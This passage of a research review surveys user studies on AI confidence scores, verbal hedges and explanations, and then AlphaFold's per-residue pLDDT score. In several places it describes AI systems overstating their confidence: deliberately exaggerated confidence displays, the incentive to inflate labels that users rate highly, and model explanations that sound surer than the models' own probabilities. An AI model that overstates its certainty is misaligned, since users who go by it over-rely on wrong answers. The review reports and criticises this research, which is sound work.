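The same caution applies to the finding about expertise. In the first version of the paper, with 95 participants, McGrath and colleagues wrote that predictions and uncertainty allowed non-experts to perform "on par with domain experts", who were people who had lived off campus in or near Cambridge. In the final version, experts' first estimates were closer to the model's than non-experts' were, but after seeing the model's estimate both groups were about equally close to it, whether or not they saw a curve. Non-experts had come to agree with the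 model as closely as experts did, which helps only when the model is right.

Knowledge of machine learning may affect how people read such curves. Participants with a strong background in it revised their estimates most when the curve was narrow, as they should, whereas the others revised by similar amounts whatever they saw. This difference matters because most users lack that background, but it needs further testing, since only nine people with a strong background saw the narrow curve. The effect of a display may also depend on its design. McGrath and colleagues cite a later experiment on forecasts of hospital beds, in which more prominent displays of uncertainty made people less willing to follow the forecast.

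### Labels that match each answer

The largest benefit appeared in an experiment that defined calibration unusually strictly. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw advice from an "AI" labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right for ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

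The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high for correct advice or low for wrong advice. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated labels, seven had labels that were high for wrong advice or low for correct advice, and five had medium labels.

| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 18 to 23 | 0 to 4 |
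| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 4 | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias, a form of overreliance, is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice to how often they kept it. A value above 1 means they gave it up more often than they kept it. Conservatism bias, a form of underreliance, is the ratio of how often people with a wrong answer still ended up wrong after right advice to how often they corrected it. The value of 6.29 means that when right advice came with a low confidence label, people who started with a wrong answer usually still ended up wrong.

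In the puzzle experiment, confidence labels are calibrated if they are always high for right answers and always low for wrong ones. This is much stricter than statistical calibration, under which ten of every 100 answers at 90% confidence should be wrong. Under the experiment's definition, those ten would count as miscalibrated. Labels that meet this definition also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers, with an AUROC of 1, which no real system can be expected to achieve.

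The experiment also didn't compare a calibrated system with a miscalibrated one. Every participant saw both accurate and misleading labels in the same session, and the high and low labels were accurate on only 8 of 15 puzzles. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore evidence that people take confidence labels at face value, so only accurate labels help them. It doesn't measure how much a developer would gain by recalibrating a model.

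Misleading labels did so little damage partly because the puzzles were so hard that most people were already wrong before they saw the labels. People who know more would start with more right answers, so confident mistakes could do more damage. Fregosi and colleagues also acknowledge that everyone solved the puzzles in the same order and that the two kinds of label came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles rather than the labels.

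Participants also rated advice as more useful when its label showed high confidence (2.48) than when it showed low confidence (1.87). Calibration affected the ratings far less. A company that judged its labels by user ratings would have a reason to overstate confidence.

### After confident mistakes

Confident mistakes can also affect how people treat later answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game. Players saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions were about invented events, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

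One group saw informative scores throughout. A second group saw ten questions with informative scores, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 more questions with informative scores. For a third group, the five answers in the middle were right but had confidence of only 10% to 40%. The first group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the second bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. After the first 15 questions, players gained an average of 5.2 cents per question in the first group, 4.0 in the second and 4.2 in the third.

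The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes. The table shows earnings from the 19th question onwards, and its last two columns cover the questions after the 40th.

| Confident mistakes | Earnings | Average late bet | Late judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
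| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

Players who saw five mistakes eventually relearned what the scores meant and judged the answers nearly as well as players who saw none, but they were still betting less at the end of the session. Sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the results don't show what would happen over weeks or months of use.

People's mistrust also spread from one subject to the other. When the confident mistakes were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and about 0.5 cents on the other. Confident errors in one field could therefore make users trust a general-purpose chatbot less even in fields where its scores are sound.

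The ordinary scores in this game were badly calibrated, although Dhuliawala and colleagues call them calibrated. Right answers, 70% of the total, had confidence between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers had between 20% and 55%, so any answer above 55% was certain to be right. The usual formula gives such scores an expected calibration error of about 0.27, which is very poor, but their AUROC, a measure of how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, is about 0.96. A player who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would be correct 91% of the time, and the first group came close to that. With feedback after every question, people can evidently learn to use badly calibrated scores, as long as the scores separate the two kinds of answer.

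### Changing the numbers on purpose

If people misread probabilities, a developer could change the displayed number to compensate. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether ordinary calibration affects what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment.

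Calibration cut the error of the rain model from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of the loan model from 0.064 to 0.006. Neither people's trust nor the correlation between their ratings and the predictions changed noticeably. The uncalibrated models were already only six to nine points off on average, so people had little improvement to notice. Correlation is also a weak test of calibration, because someone whose ratings rose in exact proportion to an inflated score would have a perfect correlation and still make bad decisions.

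The researchers then adjusted the calibrated scores using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people treat risk. It holds that people react to a stated probability p as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ = 0.71, a figure from a survey of Americans, people react to 90% as if it were about 79%, and to 10% as if it were about 17%. So an exact correction would display 90% when the real chance is about 79%. In both experiments, people's ratings followed the predictions more closely with an approximate version of this correction than with calibration alone. Reported trust stayed the same. Nizri and colleagues did not measure whether people made better choices.

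*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) measured accuracy and makes the strongest case for exaggerating confidence. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. In the initial data, participants changed their answer only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were.

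The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the distortion that would make people's final answers most accurate. If A is the logit of the advice, the displayed probability is

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the ordinary score. A larger β makes all the advice look more certain without changing which answer it favours. With β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and no score appears below 73%.

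For each task, 50 people in the United States saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy improved more with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, the benefit was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant for both countries together (p = 0.009).

Exaggerating confidence worked because people were following good advice too rarely. On paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Every answer in the game also counted, and there was no safe alternative. With the stakes used earlier, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the same distortion with β = 1 would display an 80% chance as 92%. A user who applied the 90% threshold would follow that answer and lose 1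 point on average.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use. They also gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration could worsen both overreliance and underreliance when stakes are high or tasks are demanding. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, since the two experiments had different designs and only theirs followed people's reactions over time. But their results suggest that exaggerating confidence is risky, because the system will make more mistakes at high confidence, and users who discover them may bet less on all its answers. Human-aligned calibration avoids this problem because it adapts scores to the user's own confidence while keeping the scores accurate.

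### Overall accuracy, similar cases and prediction sets

A developer could instead give users one figure for the system's overall accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, although copying every answer should have brought them close to 76%. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to accept conflicting advice, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point on the confidence scale. The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people. Still, knowing the AI's overall accuracy clearly wasn't enough to make them give up their own answers.

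*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants about an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve their decisions. Telling them how it had done on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, even though they made better decisions.

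A system's record on similar cases can show that it does worse than its average for a particular subgroup. In the earlier example, where a 95% score was too high for children, a parent who saw the record for children would know to be careful. The method requires enough similar cases with known outcomes and a sensible measure of similarity. An unfamiliar input may have no similar cases, but the system could show the user that none were found.

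Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial of prediction sets. People who saw conformal sets made more accurate decisions than people who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee. Both kinds of set offered alternatives, so the improvement must come from letting the size vary with the case. The trial compared two kinds of set, so it doesn't show that a set is better than a single answer with a percentage beside it.

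A year later, Hullman and colleagues still called the value of such sets for human decisions elusive. In the blog post *Conformal prediction and people* (2024), a researcher designing an experiment on the subject asks whether an interval with a misleading guarantee might still be better than no uncertainty estimate. The apartment experiment gives reason to doubt that it would be, since people moved towards the model's estimate even when the curve should have made them hesitate.

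### Why the results differ

The experiments on income prediction disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both results are compatible with a small benefit from showing uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues found that showing uncertainty improved accuracy by a quarter of a standard deviation. An experiment with 36 people in each group, like that of Zhang and colleagues, has only about a one in five chance of detecting an improvement of that size. Zhang and colleagues also chose equal numbers of cases from each band of confidence, which gave them many hard cases where neither the person nor the model did well.

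Confidence scores can help more on tasks that people do badly alone. Participants correctly identified 36% of the plants and animals unaided, compared with 65% of the incomes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. When there are six labels to choose from, users can also see from a percentage how far the top suggestion is ahead of the next one. But in both cases, much of the possible benefit comes from following the AI more often, which becomes overreliance when the AI is worse than the person.

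People usually need information that the AI lacks to be more accurate than it is. In Marusich and colleagues' first experiment, people and the AI had the same information, and only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who didn't see it. When people do have additional information, calibrated scores may not be enough, as *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) also notes.

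In most of these experiments, people who rejected the AI's answer had to fall back on their own guess, which was usually worse. In real use they may have a better option. Someone with a rash, for example, can see a doctor. Zhang and colleagues' participants were better at choosing when to rely on the AI, and this could have led to more accurate final answers if they had been able to send the low-confidence cases to an expert. The betting game is closer to real use in this respect, because players could bet little or nothing on a doubtful answer, and they earned more money when the scores were informative.

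The experiments also differed in feedback. Participants learned the outcomes in the income, betting, rain and loan experiments, but not when judging rents or using exaggerated advice. Nizri and colleagues give the clearest sign that this matters. They showed one group probabilities like those in the corrected version but made the outcomes random, and that group's ratings followed the predictions significantly less closely. Participants evidently learned from the outcomes as well as the stated probabilities, which users can't do if they never find out what happened.

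## Experiments with verbal hedges and explanations

Chatbot users usually see prose rather than a confidence percentage, so they have to judge from the wording how much to trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers, using 301 participants in the United States.

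### What readers infer from an explanation

Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions.

Participants never saw the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 1. For trivia, they used P(True), the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true.

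In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. For the other 179, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded more or less certain. The table compares the models' confidence with the readers' estimates. "Matched wording" means that the explanation sounded as certain as the model's probabilities implied.

| Model | Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
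|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's probabilities | 0.104 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's probabilities | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2 | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.60 |
| PaLM 2 | Readers, matched wording | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| Small GPT-4o | The model's probabilities | 0.141 | 0.78 |
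| Small GPT-4o | Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.59 |
| Small GPT-4o | Readers, matched wording | 0.111 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference in calibration error between a model and its readers, and the discrimination gap as the difference in AUROC. Readers of ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' probabilities distinguished them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

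The discrimination gap is better supported than the calibration gap. The calibration gap was small for the trivia questions, and the choice of questions may have enlarged it elsewhere. The researchers picked questions that spread each model's confidence evenly, so an unusually large share were hard. The small GPT-4o was right on 85% of the original 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those selected. A reader who correctly expected 85% from such a model would look overconfident on the selected questions. The selection can't explain why readers were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

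Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Across the three models, readers' confidence rose with length, but their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without explanations. Both figures are low because the wording in this comparison was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

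Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models write more confidently than their probabilities warrant. People who rate answers during training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training may favour them. A model that has already given an answer may also write whatever best fits that answer. The experiment can't separate these causes. Its prompts also encourage the second by giving the model an answer and asking it to explain it.

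### Matching the words to the confidence

Readers were most confident when an explanation began "I am sure", less so with "I am somewhat sure" and least with "I am not sure". A simple remedy might therefore be to choose the phrase according to the model's probability.

The researchers simulated such a system by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They could do this because different participants had seen the same question with different wordings. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Matching the wording to confidence closed about one third to two thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model.

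These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 0.20, so a little over half of the improvement remained. Another 81 people read ordinary explanations that the models had rewritten to sound either more or less sure. The results were similar, so the benefit doesn't depend on one stock phrase.

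Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an option themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one, much like the people predicting incomes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

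UC Irvine (2025) announced the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but the models in it date from 2022 to 2024, so its figures are weak evidence of how well a current model's prose reflects its confidence. The finding about readers is more lasting. They took length as a sign of accuracy and adjusted their belief when the text plainly expressed doubt. People with several more years' experience of chatbots may read them differently, but the experiment gives no sign that knowing the subject would help, since participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

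### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge is more useful to someone who can look up the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of them right and four wrong.

One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers had registered the main comparisons in advance.

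| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, and neither was significant.

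Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy when they compared "I'm not sure" directly with "It's not clear", so their results don't show that only the first wording works. The only clear difference was that people were less willing to use the system that spoke in the first person. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%.

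An exploratory analysis looked separately at the questions the AI got wrong. On these, people who saw no hedges were right only 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. In the two groups with hedges, accuracy depended on whether the particular answer carried one:

| | First-person, no hedge on this answer | First-person, hedge | Impersonal, no hedge on this answer | Impersonal, hedge |
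|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Hedges therefore reduced overreliance but did not remove it. They also led people to reject some right answers, more often with the impersonal wording.

The researchers attached these hedges at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without, and the hedges' AUROC for predicting errors was 0.5. The hedges could still help because the AI was right only half the time and people who doubted it could consult better sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly have led people to check correct answers.

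Readers also have to guess why a system hedges. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or following a rule against giving medical advice, and readers who see a hedge as a legal formality have good reason to ignore it.

### The whole answer or its parts

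A hedge at the start of a paragraph doesn't show which sentence is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested whether more detail helps in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Their design, much of it borrowed from Kim and colleagues, used eight medical questions, half of which a small version of GPT-4o answered wrongly. They divided 192 people into four equal groups. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer.

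A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning, with the main claim in one box, arguments for and against it in others, and a percentage on each. For the fourth, the interface shaded individual words by how improbable the model had found them. If a word consists of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_n, its uncertainty was

$$u = 1 - \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an uncertainty of about 29%. Darker red meant greater uncertainty, and readers could set the minimum uncertainty for highlighting a word.

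| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Right answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, and the increase was not detectably different when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This may be because token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. A false sentence in ordinary medical language may have little shading, which readers could take as a sign that it is true.

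The diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, led people to check answers less. Those who saw it opened a link from the answer on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less sure of their own answers. One participant wrote that they hadn't checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources. Accuracy stayed the same, so if they are right, the diagram was no better a guide than the sources it replaced.

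Besides their level of detail, the three displays differed in appearance (a bar, a diagram and coloured text) and in how their estimates were produced. The percentages came from asking the model, while the shading came from token probabilities. The researchers accepted these differences because each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. The results therefore apply to these three displays, and another way of marking doubtful sentences might do better. The underlying estimates may also have been too confident to help anyone, because the researchers left overconfidence uncorrected to keep the test realistic.

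### A probability or a reason

A system can explain its answers and let users judge the reasons, instead of indicating how uncertain its answers are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three experiments on this approach. In the one where participants knew the AI's overall accuracy, they saw its answer to a visual puzzle and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not make them more accurate.

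The next experiment compared explanations with probabilities. Each of 100 university students attempted ten puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern. One group of 20 worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answers, which were wrong on four of the ten puzzles. Students caught an error if they rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one from eight options. Those who read a language model's explanations caught 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while those who saw a probability for each option caught 30 of 80 (37.5%).

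The evidence for probabilities is weaker than the gap between those two figures suggests. Across the four groups with AI, the differences in error-catching narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The two groups also saw different systems on different puzzles. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on this kind of puzzle, so the network's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The probabilities were also the network's raw, uncalibrated softmax outputs.

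A third experiment, with 80 students and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, gave the opposite result. This time ChatGPT-5 produced all the answers, explanations and probabilities, and it was again wrong on four out of ten questions.

| | Puzzles, explanation | Puzzles, probability | LSAT, explanation | LSAT, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
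| Caught its errors | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Right answers overall | 57.0% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, explanations helped people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. The group that saw explanations was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and it was statistically significantly more accurate than the other groups. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for catching errors, so one of them may be a mistake.) People still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

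One plausible reason for the reversal is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Another is that the network often showed uncertainty on the puzzles by spreading its probability over several options, whereas ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT questions. The experiments differed in task, model and form of explanation, so they can't show which of these mattered.

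### When two systems disagree

Users who consult more than one system also have to compare percentages that may not mean the same thing. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a trivia tournament with nine teams of experienced players (23 people in all) and 16 AI agents. For some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer.

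The teams were right 42.8% of the time on their own and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers, which shows how much experts can gain from help that is sometimes wrong. But confidence scores contributed little. The researchers used video recordings to note what teams cited when they revised their answers. Teams cited confidence scores in just 2.2% of decisions, and far more often relied on agreement between the AIs or on their own knowledge. When they did cite the scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, though that figure rests on few cases.

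In one example, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the two AIs, which produced their scores in different ways, so picking the answer with the higher score was a poor rule. The team kept its own answer of nitrogen, which the second AI had confirmed. Such confirmation can also mislead people. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

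Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation pointed to specific clues in the question. But they also favoured explanations with quotations or wording repeated from the question. An understanding of the question and coherent reasoning were better indicators of a right answer. These are correlations from real play, and agents that wrote good explanations may have differed in other ways.

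The tournament also tested delegation, the choice to let an AI act before seeing its answer. In the buzzer rounds, AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf, at the risk of a penalty, unless the team muted them. Players had to make this choice before they could see an answer's confidence score or explanation, so they relied on each AI's record. One team asked to mute an agent after it buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

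Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting the AI than Gor and colleagues estimate they would have earned without muting, and they gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed. Teams usually muted the AI later than they should have, often after it had already lost them points. Still, people who learn the outcome of every question can evidently form a useful view of when to delegate.

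### Telling people about a system's limits

A developer can try to supply some of that experience by describing the system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this on 418 people in the UK, using a tool similar to the one in the rash example. Participants saw pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a map of the areas that had influenced the score.

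They also saw a "reliability score", another form of warning about unfamiliar inputs. It compares the network's features for a picture, layer by layer, with those of the most similar training examples. A low score means the picture is unlike the training examples, even if the melanoma score looks decisive. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was only 11.

The groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One saw no examples, while others saw examples where the AI was confident, examples where it was not, or one of each. The last group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's output a lot even though the lesion was the same. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the AI's prediction in each of 15 cases and how accurate they thought it was.

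Compared with no examples, only the demonstration of the AI's fragility detectably changed how well people's trust was calibrated, and only on some measures. Whether the examples were encouraging or discouraging didn't matter. Trust also didn't come closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases, but participants were never told the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read. Which of five sets of cases a person received explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. Much of this difference could come from how the researchers measured calibration, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's cases. If everyone gave a rating of 70% regardless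 of what they saw, people whose AI was about 70% accurate would appear well calibrated and the rest would not. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

All the groups saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show whether a familiarity warning helps lay users. It does suggest that a few minutes of instruction won't make people use such a warning well.

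### What a score leaves out, and what an explanation leaves out

Few experiments have given people both confidence information and explanations, but *Why not both?* (2025) did so with 112 people predicting salaries from census records. All of them saw the model's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only these, a second also saw how often the model correctly identified each salary group, and a third saw all of this plus charts of which facts had influenced the prediction.

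Every group that saw confidence scores ended up more accurate than the model's 75%, and adding explanations did not clearly improve accuracy further. The groups with the most information were already more accurate before seeing the model's prediction, so comparisons between groups are uncertain. People gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, people who also had explanations became slightly less accurate after seeing them, possibly because the explanatory charts made wrong predictions more persuasive.

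The explanations improved people's understanding of the model. In a test afterwards, people who had seen them were better at identifying which facts mattered most, what change would reverse a prediction and what the model would predict for someone new. The test also asked people to spot the model's errors, but the paper's abstract does not list that among the gains, so understanding how a model reaches its answers may not help people tell which answers are wrong.

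Even that understanding depends on the explanation being correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), about 200 people used explanations to try to predict a model's outputs. Those whose explanations were 70% correct did about 15 percentage points worse than those whose explanations were fully correct. Chatbot users aren't told what percentage of a chatbot's account of its own reasoning is correct. In the experiment on matched wording, GPT-3.5 argued for being sure or unsure of the same answer, depending on which the researchers requested.

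For the person with the rash, a well-calibrated 90% shows how often answers like this one are right, which is what the threshold rule requires, but not whether the system has mistaken a shadow for part of the rash. An explanation that mentions a dark, uneven border can expose that mistake, because the person can check their skin and see no such border. If the border is there, though, the explanation doesn't show whether diagnoses like this one are right 60% or 95% of the time, and a longer explanation would probably only make the diagnosis more convincing.

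A score requires less of the user than an explanation does, because the developer can check it against past cases, but it may fail without warning on an unfamiliar picture. An explanation is useful only to the extent that the user can check it. The law-test questions contained everything a careful reader needed to test the argument. With skin disease, a nurse can compare the stated reasons with the patient in the room, but a patient reading the explanation may have nothing to check it against.

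## Confidence in use by biologists and nurses

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and a wrong decision had little effect on them. Biologists who use AlphaFold and nurses who screen for eye disease in Thailand rely on AI systems in their jobs. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, always gives an answer, with a confidence score for every part of it, but the Google retinal screening system the nurses use gives no answer if the photograph isn't good enough.

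### A score for each part of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that usually folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape by experiment is slow and sometimes fails. In 2021, experimental structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of residues alone.

Its confidence score is the pLDDT, or predicted local distance difference test, which gives each residue a number from 0 to 100. The test behind it compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. For each residue, it takes all the neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and checks whether the prediction puts them at the right distance. If s_t is the share of those distances that are wrong by less than t ångströms, the residue's accuracy is

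$$\text{lDDT} = 100 \times \frac{s_{0.5} + s_1 + s_2 + s_4}{4}$$

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and the predicted distance is within 0.5 Å of the true distance for 12 of them, within 1 Å for 16, within 2 Å for 18 and within 4 Å for all 20. The residue's accuracy is 100 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1)/4, or 82.5.

The developers could calculate this figure during training because they used proteins with known structures. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) describes how a separate part of the network, the confidence head, learned to predict it. The head divides the scale into 50 bins and gives each one a probability, and the pLDDT is the probability-weighted average of the bins. A new protein has no experimental structure to compare with, so the biologist sees only the head's estimate.

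A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a prediction that the distances around the residue will score about 90 out of 100, not a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. pLDDT is calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 90 do score 90 on average.

Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, tested this on 10,215 protein chains with about 2.8 million residues. The structures had all come out after the cut-off date for AlphaFold's training data. The best straight line through the results was

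$$\text{lDDT} \approx 0.967 \times \text{pLDDT} + 1.9$$

On this line, residues with a pLDDT of 90 have an average accuracy of 88.9, and those with a pLDDT of 50 average 50.3, so calibration was very good. The correlation was 0.73, so the score explains about half of the variation in accuracy between residues. A single residue's accuracy can still be far above or below its score. The test could also include only proteins whose structures experimenters had solved, and those may be easier to predict.

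AlphaFold's public database, which holds more than 200 million predictions, colours each residue by its score:

| pLDDT | Colour | How to read the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | Dark blue | Backbone accurate, and about 80% of side chains point the right way |
| 70 to 90 | Light blue | Backbone generally correct |
| 50 to 70 | Yellow | Low confidence |
| Below 50 | Orange | Probably no fixed shape, so not to be read as a structure |

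The backbone is the chain itself, and the side chains are the groups of atoms that stick out from it and do much of a protein's chemistry.

### How biologists use the score

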